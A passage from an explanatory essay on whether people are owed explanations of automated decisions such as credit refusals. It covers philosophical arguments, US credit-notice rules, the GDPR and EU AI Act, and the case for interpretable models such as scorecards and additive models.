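The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh turns this intuition into an argument about rights in *The Right to Explanation*. She starts with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest, try and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. The modern counterpart is a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., where the city introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poor teachers and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret, so the teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

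Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. To count as a right, a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably refuse. Vredenburgh calls the relevant interest informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to speak up for their interests when an institution makes its rules, adjust their behaviour to existing rules, and get mistakes and unfair treatment put right.

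The duty to explain applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because they have coercive power or distribute goods that people can't easily do without. It applies whether or not these institutions use AI, since an office full of clerks can be just as opaque. A bank's model is therefore held to the same standard as the loan officers before it, and lenders who never explained much were already open to the same objection.

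Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to test whether people still need reasons if they can see evidence of wrongdoing or auditors can look for it. Behm applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on the personality test that the employers used. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might discriminate illegally and complained to the federal employment regulator. He needed no explanation from the employers to do this. But most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they would have learned nothing from "red". To contest a decision, they would need to know which rule the employer applied and why the employer considers it a good rule, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. To plan, they need a causal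 explanation of what generally leads to the outcome they want.

This is a good argument against giving applicants raw evidence. It is less convincing against audits, because an auditor knows what a personality test is for and can compare thousands of applicants. Vredenburgh partly concedes this by noting that US discrimination cases start with suspicious statistical patterns, which employers must then justify.

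Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues take a more modest position in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They treat explanation as one tool for holding AI systems to account, alongside empirical evidence of how a system performs and theoretical guarantees about its behaviour. They also observe that the law tends to require reasons only when a decision has affected somebody else, it would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, and there is some ground for suspecting that it was. If the question is whether a lender treats women worse than men, figures on ten thousand applications are better evidence than any single letter, but they won't show our applicant that the bank has confused her with someone of the same name.

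Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. According to MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. These objections apply less to Vredenburgh's version of the right than to a universal one, because hers applies only where the stakes are high and she accepts that an explanation of a refused benefit is useless without an appeals process. Sometimes it is better to give people more ways to get the good in question, so that less depends on any one decision. The case for owing people reasons seems strongest when they can act on those reasons and have somewhere to take a complaint.

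### The duty to give reasons in public administration

Public bodies faced this problem long before they used models. English lawyers justify making administrators state their reasons in two ways, which Vredenburgh takes from a standard textbook on judicial review. Other people can use the reasons to predict how the body is likely to decide in future, and the person who lost can use them to find out whether there are grounds for an appeal. The loan applicant has the same interests in planning and contesting. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that before stopping welfare payments, an agency must tell recipients why it proposes to do so.

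American administrative law also requires reasons at an earlier stage. Before making a new rule, an agency publishes a notice explaining why the rule is needed and what authority it has to make it, and then invites comments. Vredenburgh asks readers to imagine that the telecommunications regulator had asked the public, without explanation, whether internet providers should treat all data equally. Few people could have given a useful answer. Claimants would have the same difficulty if a benefits agency consulted them about a new risk model without saying which factors would count against them.

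Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that those who govern must exercise their power in a way that can be widely known and, if necessary, challenged. Lazar warns that opaque computational systems may make this impossible. The argument fits a welfare office better than a bank, since a bank does not govern its customers. Vredenburgh's argument is more promising for banks. It holds that people can't reasonably go without credit in a society where they need it to buy a home or pay for an education.

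### Cost and gaming

The most serious objection concerns cost. A simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone, a detailed one may be accurate but too hard for most people to understand, and one tailored to each person's needs would be very expensive. Vredenburgh responds that institutions owe people only a plain description of the general rules and the reasons for them, and that people should have free access to experts who can help them use that description.

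People can sometimes challenge a decision when they know only the general rule behind it. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to seasonal workers who had earned almost nothing in some fortnights. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

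But Vredenburgh's other welfare example supports the opposite conclusion. When Indiana automated its eligibility process, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and could no longer ring a caseworker to find out which paper was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign. A general account of the rules would not have helped them much, because they needed one fact about their own case. Vredenburgh would bring back the caseworkers. That is sensible, but it costs money, and saving on caseworkers is a common motive for automating.

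Vredenburgh argues that algorithms make explanation take less effort, because software can now identify and weigh the criteria behind a decision. The methods in the previous section do need few resources to run on an ordinary credit model, though not on a large language model. Vredenburgh also acknowledges that a simplified account may give people an illusion of understanding. When a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right would therefore forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. A more abstract explanation is enough when a decision distributes benefits.

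Lenders also worry about gaming. Applicants who learn what raises their scores can change those things without becoming more likely to repay. Vredenburgh's answer is to tell people about the causes of good outcomes instead of the proxies a model uses. If our applicant learns that a smaller debt makes repayment easier and pays some of hers off, she raises her score and becomes a safer borrower. If she learns instead that old accounts raise her score, she may keep an unused card open, which doesn't affect whether she can repay a loan.

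This works only for inputs that are causes. Many models get part of their accuracy from proxies, and lenders using them must either reveal something that people can game or give an explanation that omits factors that affected the decision. Omitting those factors conflicts with US and EU law. Experience is somewhat reassuring. American creditors have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and they still lend on a very large scale.

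### Credit refusals in the United States

The adverse action notices that American lenders send to refused applicants are the clearest example of this view in law. The principal reasons in a notice must be specific and, in the words quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to the circular, the notices help to prevent and identify discrimination, because a creditor has to explain itself, and they let consumers correct mistakes or improve their credit.

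Every refused applicant can get a notice without having to show that anything went wrong. Vredenburgh thinks this is right for credit, because one lender's decision usually matters more to a person than one employer's rejection. But the notices explain less than Vredenburgh's argument calls for. A notice that lists "length of residence", for example, doesn't explain why a bank should care how long someone has lived at an address, so an applicant who thinks it shouldn't has little to argue against.

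The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that cannot tell which factors mattered in an opaque model's decision. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a creditor had to give specific reasons even if its own model prevented it from identifying them accurately. In effect, a lender that could not explain a model's refusals could not lawfully use the model to refuse people. The 2023 circular dealt with the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the circular as saying that creditors may not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons do not accurately and specifically describe why they refused the applicant.

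Neither circular is in force today. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that also withdrew dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the compliance burden, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because it meant to go on reviewing the documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them in the notice. By December 2026, the CFPB said on its page for the 2023 circular only that the content had been archived.

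The withdrawal did not remove lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons, even when they use a neural network. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted, and it applied before 2022. The withdrawal did remove an explicit official statement that complexity is no excuse. Lenders also face less risk of enforcement by the CFPB, which said it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Banks have other supervisors, and the notice names the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

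A later rule, which the CFPB published in April 2026, could matter more to people who want to contest a refusal. It amends Regulation B from 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, whatever the lender intended. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The listed changes don't include adverse action notices, but an applicant who learns from her notice that the bank considered a factor common among, say, black applicants can now do less with that information under the regulation. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association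 of community developers sued over the changes in October.

The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower refused because of a rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history, which an applicant is unlikely to guess.

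From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). They must also show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct it. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's new rules extend the definition of financial services to those two activities. An applicant who sees all the data can more easily spot an error, such as somebody else's unpaid debt, but she would still need the federal notice to learn which item led to the refusal.

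### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

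That list does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h), however, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* identifies the two sides of the controversy over whether this amounted to a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, and that people could expect only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, which requires something much closer to an explanation.

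The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who takes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends credit scores to lenders, which then decide. In December 2023 the Court held that the scoring itself counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises the ruling. Otherwise the lender alone would have counted as taking the decision, without knowing how the agency had calculated the score.

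The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever result the score produces. Whether a decision counts as automated is still a matter of degree and depends on how much independent judgement the employee exercises.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more than it already had.

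The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, but the court found that she could not understand from this how the score had come about. The information also showed her to have very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not afford €10 a month.

The 2019 decision became final, but the agency gave her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency owed her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert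 said the agency should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much.

The CJEU first interpreted the word "meaningful" in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information and the Romanian version relevant information, while the German and English words can mean both understandable and worth having. The court decided that all these meanings apply together. It also reasoned that people can hardly express their point of view on a decision or contest it without understanding the reasons for it, so the article gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. For solely automated decisions, this largely settles the argument in favour of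 Selbst and Powles.

The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, would have to explain why the good result it had reported to CK, based on equal weighting, differed from the bad one on which the operator had acted.

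The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so much of the expert's list seems a poor way to explain the decision to CK. The Court added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve anyone of the duty to explain them. The CFPB's 2022 circular had taken the same position on credit models, but the Court's ruling binds national courts across the EU.

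A sufficient explanation must at least let CK tell which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a counterfactual explanation, but it did not say who should choose which data to vary.

The Vienna court also worried that if CK could not verify what the agency told her, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. The CJEU did not give her the formula, but it gave her some means of checking. She can see the credit profile that the agency produced for the operator and, under a different part of Article 15, the personal data that went into the decision.

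The Court instead addressed the problem in its answer on trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

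This seems a fair answer to the objection from secrecy. The company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy, but its competitors still learn nothing, and the authorities' staff are legally bound to professional secrecy. Arthur Cox, writing for companies, finds disclosure "concerning" and suggests that they prepare a simple explanation in the hope of never having to reveal the technical details. That should satisfy everybody if the explanation is accurate, but a person who receives an inaccurate one may have no reason to suspect it, and then the authority will never look at the model.

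The case also shows how hard it can be for a person to enforce this right. CK won in 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna, where the local court still had to apply the ruling. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far, which is a good argument for Vredenburgh's free advocates.

These rights may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a larger package, the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. When the AI part of the package became law in July 2026, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the GDPR part, according to the law firm White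 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Unless they adopt the GDPR amendments, the current text and the Court's reading of it continue to apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right does not apply when a loan officer considers the model's score, looks at the file and makes up her own mind, because the decision is then not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act covers that situation by giving a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, stresses that the right applies even with a human in the loop.

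Article 86 covers a decision only if it rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or determine eligibility for public benefits. AI in medical devices generally falls under Annex I instead, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask about a diagnosis from such a device. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so fully automated refusals fall mainly under the GDPR.

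Article 86 requires less information about the model than the CJEU does, and more about the people who use it. A good explanation of a refused loan would include whether the loan officer could depart from the score, whether she did, and what else she considered.

It is hard to say when the right takes effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules and set the following timetable.

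| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which the amendment keeps |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, requirements and obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk systems under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

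The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation does not change it, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

On the most natural reading of the Act, the loan applicant cannot yet demand an explanation under Article 86, though a court might disagree. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. The applicant's lawyer could answer that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly and so does not depend on Article 6(2). The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the rules in Chapter III apply, the Act covers the organisations that supply and use it only once its design changes significantly after that date. This limit applies to every credit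 model in use in December 2026, because the Chapter III rules do not apply until December 2027.

She may not be able to demand one in 2028 either, if her bank keeps the old design. The preamble to the amending regulation also allows suppliers to keep selling new copies of an existing type and model on the old terms, as long as the design stays the same. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not anyone redesigns them. Until then, a benefit claimant whose caseworker relied on a risk score will have to use national administrative law to obtain the reasons.

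## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

A right to reasons lets a bank use any model whose results it can explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, institutions should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, so that the model's own workings are the explanation.

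Proponents of this view object mainly to explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. If an imitation matched the opaque model in every case, a bank could use the imitation instead. If it doesn't, it is wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell which. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes the model to one applicant in ten.

Even an imitation that matches a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model reached them. American courts use models to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal record but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the American data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. Its explanation would then be that a black defendant is high-risk because of his race, even though the original model does not use race. Rudin thinks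 the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, depends on race.

This argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which come from re-running the model itself. It is true of the model that our applicant would have got the loan on £45,000. Rudin objects that the bank rarely knows which change the applicant would find easiest. This is a fair criticism of how useful counterfactuals are, but they are still true.

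Rudin also has practical reasons for preferring readable models. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not know that it is missing. The tool also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin suspects that COMPAS is simple enough for people to read if the company published it.

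### Scorecards and rule lists

Suppose the bank had scored our loan applicant with a scorecard that requires 540 points.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Base | 600 |
| Income of £30,000 | +20 |
| Existing debt of £12,000 | −45 |
| Recent arrears | −60 |
| Total | 515 |

She is 25 points short. Anyone who has the card can see that she lost the most points for the arrears and the second most for her debt, while her income counted slightly in her favour. Without the arrears she would have scored 575 and got the loan, so if the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, correcting the file would reverse the decision. If the card gives 45 points for an income of £45,000, a rise to that level would bring her to exactly 540.

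These statements are exact because they are arithmetic on the model itself. SHAP has to average over the orders in which an analyst reveals the factors, but the order makes no difference here because arrears lower the score by 60 points whatever else is in the file. The bank still has to decide how to rank the reasons in its letter. If the highest income band earns 100 points, the applicant's income puts her 80 points below the best possible applicant, a larger gap than the arrears caused. If she had the scorecard, she could at least see both comparisons.

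People made scorecards by hand long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised one for parole that counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. A readable model can be prejudiced, though here the prejudice is easy to see.

Software can now design such models from data. The usual method is to search a family $\mathcal F$ of simple models for the one that solves

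$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\bigl(\text{share of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}\bigr)+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where size is the number of rules or scored items. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. If it is 0.01, the software adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For scorecards, it also restricts the points to whole numbers, for instance from −10 to 10, and usually replaces the error rate with a smoother measure of how well the scores fit the outcomes.

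Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that a program called CORELS derived from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. The program took less than a minute to find the list and prove that no other rule list did better on the formula above.

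Even a long model can allow short explanations of its decisions. Rudin describes a credit model made up of alternative grounds for refusal, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high percentage of accounts in arrears. The model might contain hundreds of such grounds, but an applicant who meets one needs to see only that one, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file. This would suit a lender that has to explain refusals but not approvals, though a validator would still have to read the whole list.

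### Additive models

Scorecards treat everyone in a band alike, so a borrower who earns £44,999 may get far fewer points than one who earns £45,000. A generalised additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each factor:

$$g(\hat y)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x_i)$$

For a loan, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of default, and $g$ converts it to log-odds. The starting value $\beta_0$ is the same for everybody. Each $f_i$ is a curve that gives the contribution of factor $i$ at every value. To explain a score, an analyst finds the height of each curve at the applicant's values and adds these heights to $\beta_0$. A validator can also check an entire curve for anything odd, such as a stretch where a higher income raises the predicted risk. Doctors found a dangerous pattern in a pneumonia risk model this way.

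A sum of separate curves cannot represent a low income and a high debt that are more dangerous together than their separate effects suggest. The remedy is to add terms for pairs of factors:

$$g(\hat y)=\beta_0+\sum_{i} f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

An analyst can draw each $f_{ij}$ as a map, with income along one side, debt along the other and colours for the effect on risk. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found that the benefit of these pair terms varied greatly across six standard datasets. In predicting bicycle rentals, a linear model had a typical error of 142 bicycles, an additive model 100, and an additive model with pairs 49, probably because the inputs interact strongly. In predicting diabetes from health surveys, the extra terms made almost no difference.

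The additive models in this comparison were Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which adapt boosted trees, a popular kind of opaque model. Boosting trains hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier trees. In ordinary boosted trees, a single tree can combine many factors, so nobody can follow how the trees add up to a prediction. Each tree in an EBM can use only one factor or one pair of factors, so all the trees that use income alone add up to a single income curve.

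### Why many equally accurate models exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that one dataset often supports many models with similar error rates. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, as *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recounts. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

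Here $L$ is a model's error on the data, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the analyst will tolerate.

In lending, for example, the set of similarly accurate models can be large because repayment depends partly on illness, redundancy and other events that no application form can record. Two models may treat arrears quite differently and still make the same number of mistakes, and data on a few thousand past borrowers is not enough to show which is right.

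Rudin uses this to explain why accurate readable models should be common. If very many models are about equally good, some are probably simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) presents the argument geometrically, with all possible models as points in a space and similar models close together. If the region of good models is wide enough, it will include some simple functions that closely approximate the complicated ones around them. Noise in the outcomes also helps, because analysts must then use simpler families of models, in which a larger fraction performs about equally well.

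*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the set of almost equally accurate models contains simpler ones, but only under certain assumptions, so a bank cannot know in advance that its data will yield one. A loan officer may also be unable to follow a function that is mathematically simpler. Rudin treats similar accuracy from very different methods on the same data as an encouraging sign, although the readable model may still be hard to find.

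A large set also gives a bank some choice. As Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, users can ask for properties such as fairness without losing performance. The bank could, for example, require that a higher income never raises the predicted risk.

The choice between equally accurate models is less welcome for our applicant. Suppose another scorecard is just as accurate on past borrowers but deducts only 30 points for arrears and deducts more than the first card for a short time in one's job. If she has been in her job for years, she scores 545 on this card and gets the loan. The reasons for refusing her were perfectly faithful to the first card, but they do not explain why the bank chose it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that earlier researchers called this a "crisis of justifiability".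 Models disagree most near the cut-off, and their disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

Opaque models have the same problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medical diagnosis, warns that if a hospital relies on a single model, some patients' results will depend on a random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training. Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find easiest to interpret. This does not help a person refused under the chosen model, but it does mean that somebody chose the model and could have to defend that choice.

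Similarly accurate models may also disagree less in practice than in theory. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) trained readable models to predict reoffending and found that similarly accurate ones could agree on individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. It proposes giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of these models produces. That policy would be expensive for a bank. If it lent to everyone who passed at least one of ten scorecards, it would make more loans and probably have more defaults. Raising the cut-off to compensate would mean refusing other people.

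### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's proposal is harder to accept where a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily such a trade-off, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, like those in a loan file. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. One team instead entered a readable additive model, which did as well as the opaque models and won a prize.

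Rudin's other main example is predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, which helped them find and correct mistakes in the data. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they give every method the same fixed data.

Broader comparisons in credit scoring are less favourable to this view. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 study of 41 methods found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently scored 3 to 5 AUC points higher. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 50 points and a perfect model 100.

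Additive models have narrowed the gap since then. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability, which still allows for readable models performing worse on some datasets.

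A larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities such as the size of a loss. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best. A bank therefore has to try several, and the methods that aim for the smallest models took significantly longer to train. The study did not include opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, a bank loses by choosing a readable one.

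The best current evidence on that comes from TabArena, a public benchmark that its founders keep updating. *TabArena* (2025) describes how they selected 51 representative prediction tasks from 1,053 available datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings of 99 entries at the end of October 2026. The table shows some of them, and its last column gives the average percentage by which the best method for each dataset would reduce the error.

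| Method | Type | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 15% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 17% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 34% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise how often each model beats the others. On the usual scale, LightGBM's lead of 156 points means it beats the EBM on about 71% of datasets, though the last column suggests the margin is usually small. Moving from a linear model to an EBM improves performance much more than moving from an EBM to boosted trees or a neural network. On this comparison alone, Rudin's position would look strong for most tabular data.

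### What tabular foundation models change

Tabular foundation models, at the top of the table, make that position harder to defend. Developers train such a model once, on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. A bank then gives it a table of past borrowers and a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. The bank has no scorecard or set of curves to print, because the prediction comes from a large neural network that processes the whole table at once.

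Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 Elo points, which means it would be expected to win on about 98% of datasets. Credit data seem to follow the same pattern. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that one of these models, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets about default. However, logistic regression is a weak baseline, and an additive model would probably have come closer to TabPFN-3.

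These results also weaken the argument from the Rashomon set. Rudin suggests defining that set by closeness to the accuracy of boosted trees, and many additive models qualify. If the benchmark is instead a foundation model that makes noticeably fewer errors, the set shrinks and may no longer contain a readable model. The theory is still valid, but it applies to fewer datasets. Half of TabArena's tasks have fewer than 10,000 rows, and only two have more than 100,000, so a large lender should run the comparison on its own data.

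Foundation models can also produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 system that reads a table and outputs the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Nobody can follow how the network chose the curves, but the predictions depend only on the curves, so a validator can check everything that affects an applicant. A bank could also use a foundation model only to measure how much less accurate its scorecard is.

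### Crowded models, images and text

An additive model is readable only if somebody can take in all its parts. The default setting of the EBM software that Koike used allows five pair terms for every factor, so a model with 30 factors could have 30 curves, plus maps for 150 of the 435 possible pairs. Koike adds that the individual shapes are often too irregular to check against what experts in the field know.

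Koike's alternative allows at most 15 maps, each with a single smooth hill or valley. It was about as accurate as ordinary additive models without pairs, but its typical error on bicycle rentals was 66, against 49 for the EBM with pairs. So there can be a trade-off between readability and accuracy even among models that count as interpretable, and a regulator that accepted any additive model might approve one that nobody has really read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models also lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many factors acting together.

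Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Heat maps that show which parts of an image a neural network is using are little help. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture showed a husky was essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it showed a flute. Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and classify the image by adding up the similarities. So far these have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. But they learn their own measure of similarity, so a radiologist could see which old scan the network had matched a shadow to without knowing why.

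Free text has no comparable substitute. An insurer could have a language model extract dates and amounts from a claim file, ask an employee to check them, and let a scorecard recommend the decision. The insurer could then explain exactly how the recommendation follows from the extracted facts, but not how the language model selected them. If the language model judges the claim itself, the insurer no longer has a decision model that people can read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that firms may have to confine such models to low-risk activities, partly because the firms don't know how the developers trained them.

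### What regulators could require

Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Rudin expects companies to resist, since they can charge for each prediction of a secret model but not for a three-line rule that anyone can copy.

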